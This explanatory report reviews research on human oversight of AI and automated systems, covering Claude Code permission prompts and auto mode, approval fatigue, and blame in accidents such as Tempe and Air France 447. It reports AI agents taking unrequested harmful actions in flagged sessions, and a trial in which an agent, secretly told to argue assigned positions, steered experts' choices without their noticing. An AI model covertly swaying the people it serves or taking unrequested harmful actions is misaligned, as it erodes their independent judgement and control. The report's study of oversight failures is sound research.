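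A short calculation helps to explain why better AI makes it harder for people to add accuracy. Take a yes-or-no decision, and again let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* her false-alarm rate. Each caught error becomes a right answer, and each rejected correct answer becomes a wrong one. So she adds accuracy only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If an AI is wrong 40% of the time, a reviewer improves its accuracy only if her catch rate is more than 1.5 times her false-alarm rate. That ratio has to be above 9 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and above 99 if it is wrong 1% of the time. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors of an AI that is 99% accurate will still lower its accuracy if she rejects more than about 0.7% of its correct answers.

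Schlicker's participants failed this test on the first ten recordings. They were 81% accurate with advice from an AI that was 90% accurate, so they must have rejected at least 9.5% of its correct advice, and about 15% if they caught half of its errors.

Reviewers can meet the condition if the AI is weak or if they have information it lacks. The Allegheny staff had such information, but Sele and Chugunova's participants did not.

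The inequality gives all mistakes equal weight, as do most of these experiments. A hospital might accept ten unnecessary follow-up tests to catch one missed cancer, so a reviewer who lowers average accuracy could still be worth having. Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison is also stricter than some employers need. An office that already uses an AI system wants to know whether a reviewer improves on that system, and one that can't measure accuracy may not know whether its staff or its machine is better.

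### How much carries over to real work?

Many of the experiments used laypeople with little at stake. The medical studies suggest that experts resist wrong advice better, but they also show that it has large effects on experts. Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference to their results.

Higher stakes should help if reviewers can see the consequences of their decisions. In an experiment described in *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026), small payments and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people overruled a faulty AI by 19 percentage points. A 30-second timer lowered it by 12 points. Decisions in offices have higher stakes than those in laboratories, but reviewers there often get little feedback and little time, so it is unclear whether a typical caseworker would do better or worse than a participant in such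 an experiment.

Experimenters also use machines that are wrong far more often than most employers would tolerate, because they need enough errors to measure. Nearly a third of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, and so was all the final advice on heart sounds. Catch rates could be lower at work, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. On the other hand, someone who uses a system for months has time to learn where it fails, though she may not. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

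Experiments probably differ most from real reviews in the information available to the reviewer. An experimenter usually gives the participant and the machine the same material to make the comparison fair, but a caseworker can phone a school, and a doctor can examine the patient again. Experiments that rule this out will tend to underestimate what a reviewer can contribute when she has the time and authority to find out more. They are more realistic for an office where the reviewer sees only a score and a summary.

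The AI in many of these studies is now old. Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments predate the current generation of language models, and Spitzer's radiologists used GPT-4. Marusich and colleagues compared their GPT-4o explanations with those of newer models and expect similar results, but they did not repeat the experiment with people.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people lower the AI's accuracy when it is better than they are at a task, and more reviewers will be in that position as AI overtakes people at more tasks. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that the more reliable an AI system becomes, the more it can cost an organisation to motivate people to oversee it well.

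## What happens when people supervise AI agents?

An AI agent takes many actions in a row, and its supervisor may see only some of them, whereas a caseworker or a doctor usually reviews one recommendation at a time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling other software or messaging other agents. Anthropic sells an agent called Claude Code that writes software. If a programmer asks it to fix a bug, it may search the project, edit several files, run the tests and edit again until they pass.

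Until August 2026, Claude Code asked permission by default before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this as a safe default, but one that prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. Users could face dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. At ten seconds each, 200 decisions take 33 minutes, during which the agent waits.

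Each request also gives the user very little information. Deleting a folder may be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the folder contains and what the agent did with it earlier, which the user may not have watched. But the user has some advantages over a caseworker, because they set the task and know what they want, and they can often run the finished software to see if it works. Anthropic suggests that trust in agents may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an output can take much more effort.

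### Approving one command at a time

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many routine requests for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives it as a reason for replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, called auto mode. As evidence, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%.

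Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but thinks a 97% approval rate suggests many users click without reading. The rate alone can't establish that, since careful reviewers could also approve 97% of prompts.

By June 2026, 49.5% of people who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. This can be reasonable for someone who runs the agent on an isolated machine where it can't do much damage. For everyone else, it means that the person formally supervising the agent is no longer doing so.

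These habits also affect how to interpret the 97% approval rate, because it covers only the prompts that still appeared. If users had silenced the most routine requests, the remaining requests probably deserved rejection more often than average. If the least careful users had turned the prompts off, those who still saw them were more careful than average, yet they approved nearly everything.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

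Anthropic measured the catch rate by planting errors. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment the researchers had set up. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it had no effect.

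The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the automated check stopped 937 of them, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only six that it had let through. Adding a person to the automated check would therefore have stopped 943 commands in total, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers were also less likely to stop the 116 commands that the check missed (5%) than the ones it caught (about 15%).

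Testers stopped the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, and about 5% of the time when it came after they had answered 50 or more prompts. If they rejected ordinary commands about as often as Claude Code's users do (3%), then by that point they were barely better than chance at telling the dangerous command from an ordinary one.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but part of it could have another cause. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired. Someone who clicks through prompts quickly is more likely to reach the fiftieth than someone who reads each one. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the timing of the swap or how many testers saw the command late.

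The testers also had little reason to care, because they were not working on their own projects and a deleted database or a leaked password would not have hurt them. Some may have guessed correctly that nothing bad could happen. A programmer protecting months of her own work might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

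Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the trial to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Cat Wu of Anthropic told him the month before publication that the main risks were far lower with auto mode than with an average human reviewer, though she may already have seen the results. The gap is too large to be explained by slightly favourable counting, but the choice of commands could matter more. Auto mode checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, and a "clearly dangerous" command is likely to be one of these. A trial that planted subtler mistakes, such as deleting a plausible but wrong file, might have favoured a person who knew the project. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the automated check blocked during the trial, so readers can't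 properly compare how well each told dangerous commands from safe ones.

In real use, harmful actions were also more common in flagged sessions with manual approval than in those using auto mode. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and a model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. It found harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, and that were at least as serious as deleting rows from a working company database, in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

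Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a business runs on). The trial is consistent with this advice if the conditions of review differ. The testers came across one dangerous command, without warning, among many routine ones. An engineer who knows that a change could take down the company's website has a single change to check and a reason to check it. The trial shows that people miss dangerous commands when they approve every step, but it is weaker evidence that they can't recognise one. It also doesn't show that the recommended review works, because nobody in the trial reviewed a high-stakes change under good conditions.

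In auto mode, Claude Code also goes back to prompting the user for approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Like the operators Bainbridge described, the user takes over when something has already gone wrong and may have to work out what the agent has been doing. But the requests are now rare, and the user knows that the check has blocked actions.

### Why people reject plans

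Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for single commands. The same people are evidently willing to reject the agent's proposals, so general deference to AI doesn't explain why they approved 97% of single commands.

Agents produce far fewer plans than commands, so users have more time to review each one. Plans are also written in ordinary language, while a shell command can be cryptic even to a programmer. And a plan depends on what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent. A programmer can correct a plan because she knows the company is about to abandon the database the plan relies on, just as an Allegheny screener could correct a score because she had heard the caller.

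A user also loses little by rejecting a plan, because the agent hasn't done anything yet and the user can ask for a better version. Rejecting a command interrupts work in progress, and the user may then have to find another way to do the same step.

Even so, the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans. Plans probably need changing far more often than commands do, and many users may have rejected a sound plan because they preferred another design or had thought of something to add. Nobody has planted bad plans to see how many of them users stop.

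Approving an agent's plan can also be nominal oversight. In Monospace Mentor's *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (2026), an experienced operations engineer describes approving his coding agent's proposal to make a small website more resilient. He says he did not understand a single word of it, but he liked resilience and assumed that the agent knew the subject. The first attempt took hours, and a separate AI review found it too flawed to save. The second seemed to work but was too elaborate to be worth maintaining, and by then he had lost a day.

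Checking every command carefully would probably not have saved him, because the work was wrong as a whole and nothing in his account suggests that any single step was dangerous. Prompts to approve individual commands can protect a user from a destructive act, but only someone who understands the plan can notice that the agent is building the wrong thing.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

An agent also makes many choices that no permission prompt mentions, such as what to measure and which method to use. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the expert still makes these choices and the agent only carries them out. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested that assumption in a randomised trial.

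Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference (estimating the effect of one thing on another) worked with Claude Code for about an hour. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. The board would extend the service to every farm if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%, and otherwise close it. To advise the board, each analyst had to make four choices, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

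| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | How much enrolled farms changed relative to others | How high their yields were, after adjusting for other differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |

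A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent was secretly instructed to argue for. A fifth coin flip determined which final recommendation it favoured. The agent had to remain honest, could not falsify data, and had to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

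Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time, which was 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German summary of the study, gives details that help explain this. In 77% of the decisions, the agent argued for its side before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no opinion yet. The agent seldom explained why a competent person might choose the other option. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

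Neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably predicted who would resist, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. The trial had only 50 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The agent's influence on the final recommendation was weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend what the agent favoured, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The agent's preference may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy their own estimate didn't support, but the evidence for this is weaker still (23 points, p = 0.110).

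However, the agent could also affect the recommendation through the four earlier choices, which changed the estimate that determined whether the service met the board's threshold. In what they label an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service from the options the coin flips had favoured alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An analyst could therefore decide independently at the last step but still rely on an estimate that the coin flips had largely determined.

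### Did the analysts know?

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and nobody suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views.

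People who are asked for their reasons normally give reasons, not the names of whoever suggested them, so the 15% need not indicate concealment or self-deception. An analyst convinced by a colleague's argument would also repeat it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the participants were persuaded or just went along, and the 60% who switched could include both.

The finding still means that an analyst's written justification is poor evidence of independent judgement. People can misreport such influence even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed students. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited their own judgement.

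The researchers state several limits. They told the agent to take sides, which ordinary agents aren't told to do. They used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, whereas an agronomist might have had firm views on how to measure productivity. The participants were also less senior than headlines about "top experts" imply. About 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), but just under a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

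Agents have preferences even when they aren't assigned any. When the researchers ran the task this way, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. So the instructions probably changed which side the agent took and how hard it argued, but the analysts would have encountered a consistent preference without them.

### Is it a mistake to follow good advice?

Research on overreliance normally counts two errors: accepting a wrong recommendation and overriding a right one. Neither could happen here because both options were defensible, and without wrong recommendations, a catch rate can't be calculated.

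The case for the analysts is fairly strong. If two methods are equally good, spending an hour choosing between them wastes time, and taking the agent's suggestion is at least as sensible as tossing a coin. The agent also seems to have improved their work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it. The analyses without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. Only 11 people worked without AI, and 新智元 says they had chosen to, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

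Advice should also have the most effect when a choice is balanced, because it is much easier to sway someone with no preference than someone who thinks one option is terrible. The 86% therefore doesn't show how often experts would follow an agent into a bad choice, especially since the agent in this trial wasn't allowed to persist with an option that the data clearly contradicted.

The options were equally defensible as methods, but together they could determine whether the farmers kept the service. Whether "productivity" means more crops from the land or more crops for the money depends on what the cooperative values, and the board had left that open. Part of the analysts' job was to notice this. An analyst who saw that the answer depended on the definition could have given the board both results and let it choose. Turner similarly says he wants to be able to explain how his conclusions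 would change under alternative choices before he puts his name to an analysis.

The harm from unexamined agreement also grows with the number of people who use the same agent. If 100 analysts all followed one agent's usual preference, their reports would agree, and readers might mistake this for 100 independent confirmations. If each analyst tossed a coin instead, the reports would differ, and anyone who compared them would see that the question was open. Herdagdelen and colleagues warn about this kind of false consensus, including in research on AI safety. It is less clear how uniform agents are. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes the agents it tested as diverse in their methods but consistent in their results.

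Following the agent was not an error in any single decision, but it often involved no oversight. When the analyst took no position and asked for no alternative, nothing she did could have changed the answer, which fits the definition of rubber-stamping even though the answer was fine. A later reviewer who looks only for mistakes won't find this problem, because the report contains no mistakes.

Users seem to keep more control when they decide the method in advance. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tested how much an agent's conclusions about a cause of disease changed when the question was framed to fit prior beliefs rather than contradict them. When the agent could choose its own analysis, the two framings produced conclusions 88 percentage points apart. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt named the effect to estimate. It was still 54 points, more than half its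 original size, when the prompt also identified which measurements came after the exposure and could therefore distort the result.

### From approving to interrupting

If people are bad at approving individual commands, they might do better to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy suggests that experienced users move in this direction. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work between one user message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for new users.

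Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, not a loss of supervision. A user who approves each step is a "gate" in Baum and Laux's terms, and seldom needs to interrupt because they can object by refusing permission. Once they turn the permission prompts off, they become a "switch" and can object only by interrupting.

That substitution also weakens the evidence. With their old way of objecting gone, experienced users would interrupt more even if they paid no more attention than before. They may also attempt harder tasks that require more guidance, as Anthropic acknowledges. And if their turns last longer, each turn offers more chances to interrupt. Even experienced users left the agent alone in 91% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures more sceptically, as evidence that experienced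 users give agents much more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, about 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. The study doesn't measure how often the agent needed correcting, so it can't show whether that is too few. Researchers would have to plant errors in unattended sessions to find out whether people who interrupt catch more than the testers who approved.

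Results from inside Anthropic are more favourable. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, presumably in part because the agent needed less help. But Anthropic used Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded, and its staff know the product unusually well.

The agent can also alert the supervisor to a decision. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. About 35% of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches. Such questions help when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but not when it is confidently wrong. A user who waits for them may make the same omission error as Skitka's students, who missed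 events when their aid did not alert them. As the coin-flip trial showed, an agent can also settle the choice it presents by arguing for one side.

Approving every action would be a poor alternative because so few actions matter. On Anthropic's public interface, through which other companies build their own agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, so a person checking every action would review about 125 to find one. People were also less involved in harder work, taking part in at most 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and at most 67% on the most complex. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit commercially if lawmakers agreed, but its own trial supports the conclusion, at least for long runs of routine commands.

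How much people approve also depends on the product. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can make an agent's autonomy a deliberate design choice, separate from its capability. Anthropic made such a choice on 14 August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. The users in the February study had to turn off approval prompts themselves, often after hundreds of sessions of seeing what the agent did. New users now start without most of those prompts. They avoid the fatigue, but they may miss the experience that taught earlier users when to interrupt.

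People can interrupt an agent only while they are watching it. By January 2026, about one in 1,000 agent turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Nuro, which Anthropic names as a customer, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished code in the morning. They can reject the code, but they can't stop an action the agent took during the night. Reviewers also have more to check, because business teams that adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and they have seen less of how the agent made each change.

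## Who is blamed when an automated system fails?

If an engineer approves an agent's overnight work and the code later brings down a website, her name is on the approval. A supervisor who accepts a risk score or a pilot who monitors an autopilot is in a similar position. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that such people often take more blame than their control over the outcome justifies. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to reduce the force on the driver. Elish says the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure may bear the moral and legal responsibility for it, which protects the technological system at that person's expense.

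Unlike most scapegoating, a moral crumple zone can form without anyone choosing whom to blame. Engineers design the machine to control normal operation and hand control to a person when something breaks, while the rules hold that person responsible throughout. If the machine did what its designers intended, the person is the only part of the system that visibly failed.

Elish argues that people concentrate blame on the operator and that the operator deserves less of it. The second claim is a judgement that depends on what the operator knew and could have done. Her evidence is mostly American news coverage and accident reports, and she leaves theories of legal liability aside.

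### Three Mile Island

At 4 am on 28 March 1979, two workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The automatic system shut down the reactor and started backup pumps, as planned. But a relief valve opened to release pressure and then jammed open, so cooling water drained out. The backup water couldn't get through either, because a worker had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

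The operators knew from the alarms that something was wrong, but not that the reactor was losing water. No instrument showed the relevant water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted, though nobody's death was attributed directly to the accident.

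The operators therefore had the power to prevent much of the damage but lacked the information to use it well. Managers had been better placed to prevent it. They had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble but kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing the valves, to save time and money.

Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. The presidential commission on the accident found systemic problems and recommended better control-room design, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish makes a good case that this was unfair to the operators, but her evidence that the press condemned them is weaker. One story she quotes says in its first paragraph that they made the accident worse because they couldn't tell what was happening in the reactor,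 which at least partly excuses them.

### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009 when ice blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot can't work without airspeed readings, so it disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode in which they no longer stopped the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

A junior pilot pulled the nose up, and a recorded voice soon called out "stall". In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the remedy is to lower the nose, but he kept pulling back. The angle, which should have been about 3 degrees, reached 41, and the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose enough to bring the reading back into range, the warning started again, which made the correct action seem like a mistake. The two pilots'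 control sticks weren't physically linked, so neither could feel when one was pushing forward and the other pulling back. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

These pilots were in a better position than the operators at Three Mile Island. Elish accepts that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from a fairly simple problem, but she argues that others had made recovery harder. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated Airbuses, and skills fade without use. The manufacturer knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. The official French report covered the crew's mistakes, poor feedback from the aircraft and inadequate training, while American news outlets led with the pilots' mistakes.

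Certification is her best explanation of how such blame can be structural. Under the American standards she cites, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, but certification does not cover whether a startled person can use that time. If the handover fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be found at fault. American regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and that rule has not changed as computers have taken over more of the flying.

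This explains why investigators might blame the pilots even if nobody is trying to protect the manufacturer. It doesn't establish how much blame the pilots deserved, because a crew can face a badly designed cockpit and still make an error that most crews would not.

### When the machine took the blame

Elish offers the Therac-25, a computerised radiation-therapy machine, as a counterexample. In the mid-1980s, it gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician typed a certain sequence of commands quickly, a software fault made the machine release radiation while indicating that it had not delivered the dose. The technician then gave the dose again. The *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline, and patients and families sued the manufacturer.

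Elish contrasts the Therac-25 with her other cases and draws out several conditions under which she would expect a moral crumple zone. One is immediate publicity. The Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Another is the operator's awareness of the failure. The reactor operators and the pilots knew that they were in trouble, but the Therac-25 technician could learn of the malfunction only from patients who complained of pain. A third is that the machine largely performs as designed, as the other two systems did and the Therac-25 did not.

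Four or five well-known accidents can't establish these conditions, but they suggest that blame may fall differently when office systems fail than when vehicles do. Wrong benefit decisions usually come to light slowly and in large numbers, as the overdoses did. In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the harm emerged over years, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. A single child's death after a supervisor closes a case is more like a plane crash, because the public learns of it at once and can see who signed the form.

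### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

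| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, with no prediction that she will enter the car's path | Still looking down |
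| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back from braking for one second | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |

The software detected Herzberg early but never correctly predicted her path. Its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane.

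Uber built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the pause began. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, the design also ruled out braking hard just to reduce the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

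Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but the system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize one set of commands over the other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's path. In the other three, it slowed the car to below 10 mph before impact.

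Vasquez had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. With the braking that police thought possible on that road, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 22 metres to stop. A watchful driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have had to notice Herzberg about 2.6 seconds before impact to stop in time. Herzberg appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night could see much further than the video suggests.

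Blame quickly moved towards Vasquez. Elish reports that soon after the crash, the Tempe police chief told a newspaper that Uber was probably not at fault, but he did not rule out charges against the driver. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. In a one-page letter, that county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought the evidence was too weak or no suitable offence existed. She also recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat could have seen.

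According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law-journal article, Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, while prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the prosecutor told the court Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer said Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

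Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), and its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It also described her long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the software driving. Uber was relying on operators to keep watching, although psychologists had known for decades that this kind of attention is unreliable.

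The case meets all of Elish's conditions. The crash became public immediately, the operator had the means to intervene, and much of the software's fatal behaviour followed its design. Only Vasquez was criminally punished, though it is harder to say that she was innocent.

### Whom do people blame in experiments?

Famous accidents may not be typical, so psychologists have studied how people assign blame in invented ones. Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) describe five studies in which participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100.

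When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, as in Tempe, they blamed the human more.

| Study | Participants analysed | Material | Extra blame for the human (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Cars with two drivers, human or machine | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Cars shared by a human and a machine | 17.5 |
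| 3 | 389 | Shared cars that killed five people when they could have killed one | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

People seem to blame a machine less when a person is present. In the second study, participants gave a fully automated car 75.6 points of blame, but only 59.5 for the same mistake when a human was supposed to be monitoring it. This is close to the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

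In Study 5, which had the best sample, the human received on average only 2.6 points more blame out of 100, compared with 10.7 in Study 4. The two studies used the same kind of material, and the gap is too large to put down to chance, so the online workers in the earlier studies probably weren't typical of the public. A difference of 2.6 points would rarely decide a case. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may be too lenient towards manufacturers, but their representative sample supports only a weak version of that claim.

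These studies also didn't examine whether the human could have prevented the crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 people about a car that drove itself successfully for a long time, then suddenly demanded that the driver take over. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been attentive, using the entertainment system, or daydreaming.

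Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to take over. They still held the driver mainly responsible in every version, and they didn't shift blame to the car or its maker when the driver was less able to respond. They also didn't clearly distinguish a driver who had chosen to read the news from one whose mind had wandered. Only 50 people read each version, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

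Participants weren't necessarily wrong about the driver reading the news, because it is reasonable to blame someone more for making himself unable to respond. The daydreamer is better evidence for Elish's argument, because people can't reliably stop their minds from wandering during a monotonous task.

Other experiments have found that people blame machines more. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, even when the situation was hard to handle. Beckers and colleagues cite several studies in which people shifted the blame to the car or its manufacturer when the person inside couldn't override the car. The results are consistent if manufacturers are protected by the presence of a person who appears able to intervene. A steering wheel or an approval button may then reduce the manufacturer's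 share of blame even if the person can't realistically use it in time.

### A jury divides the fault

In 2025, a Florida jury had to judge a driver who was plainly at fault. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in April 2019 with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it, and the car went through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026).

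Tesla's lawyers accused the plaintiffs of "blaming the car" when the driver, McGee, had "admitted and accepted responsibility" (Value the Markets, *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*). The jury assigned most of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages (iFeng, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026).

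The plaintiffs argued that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the judge's pretrial ruling also mentioned a 2016 Tesla video with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Few companies have described nominal oversight so openly, though the footage turned out to be staged.

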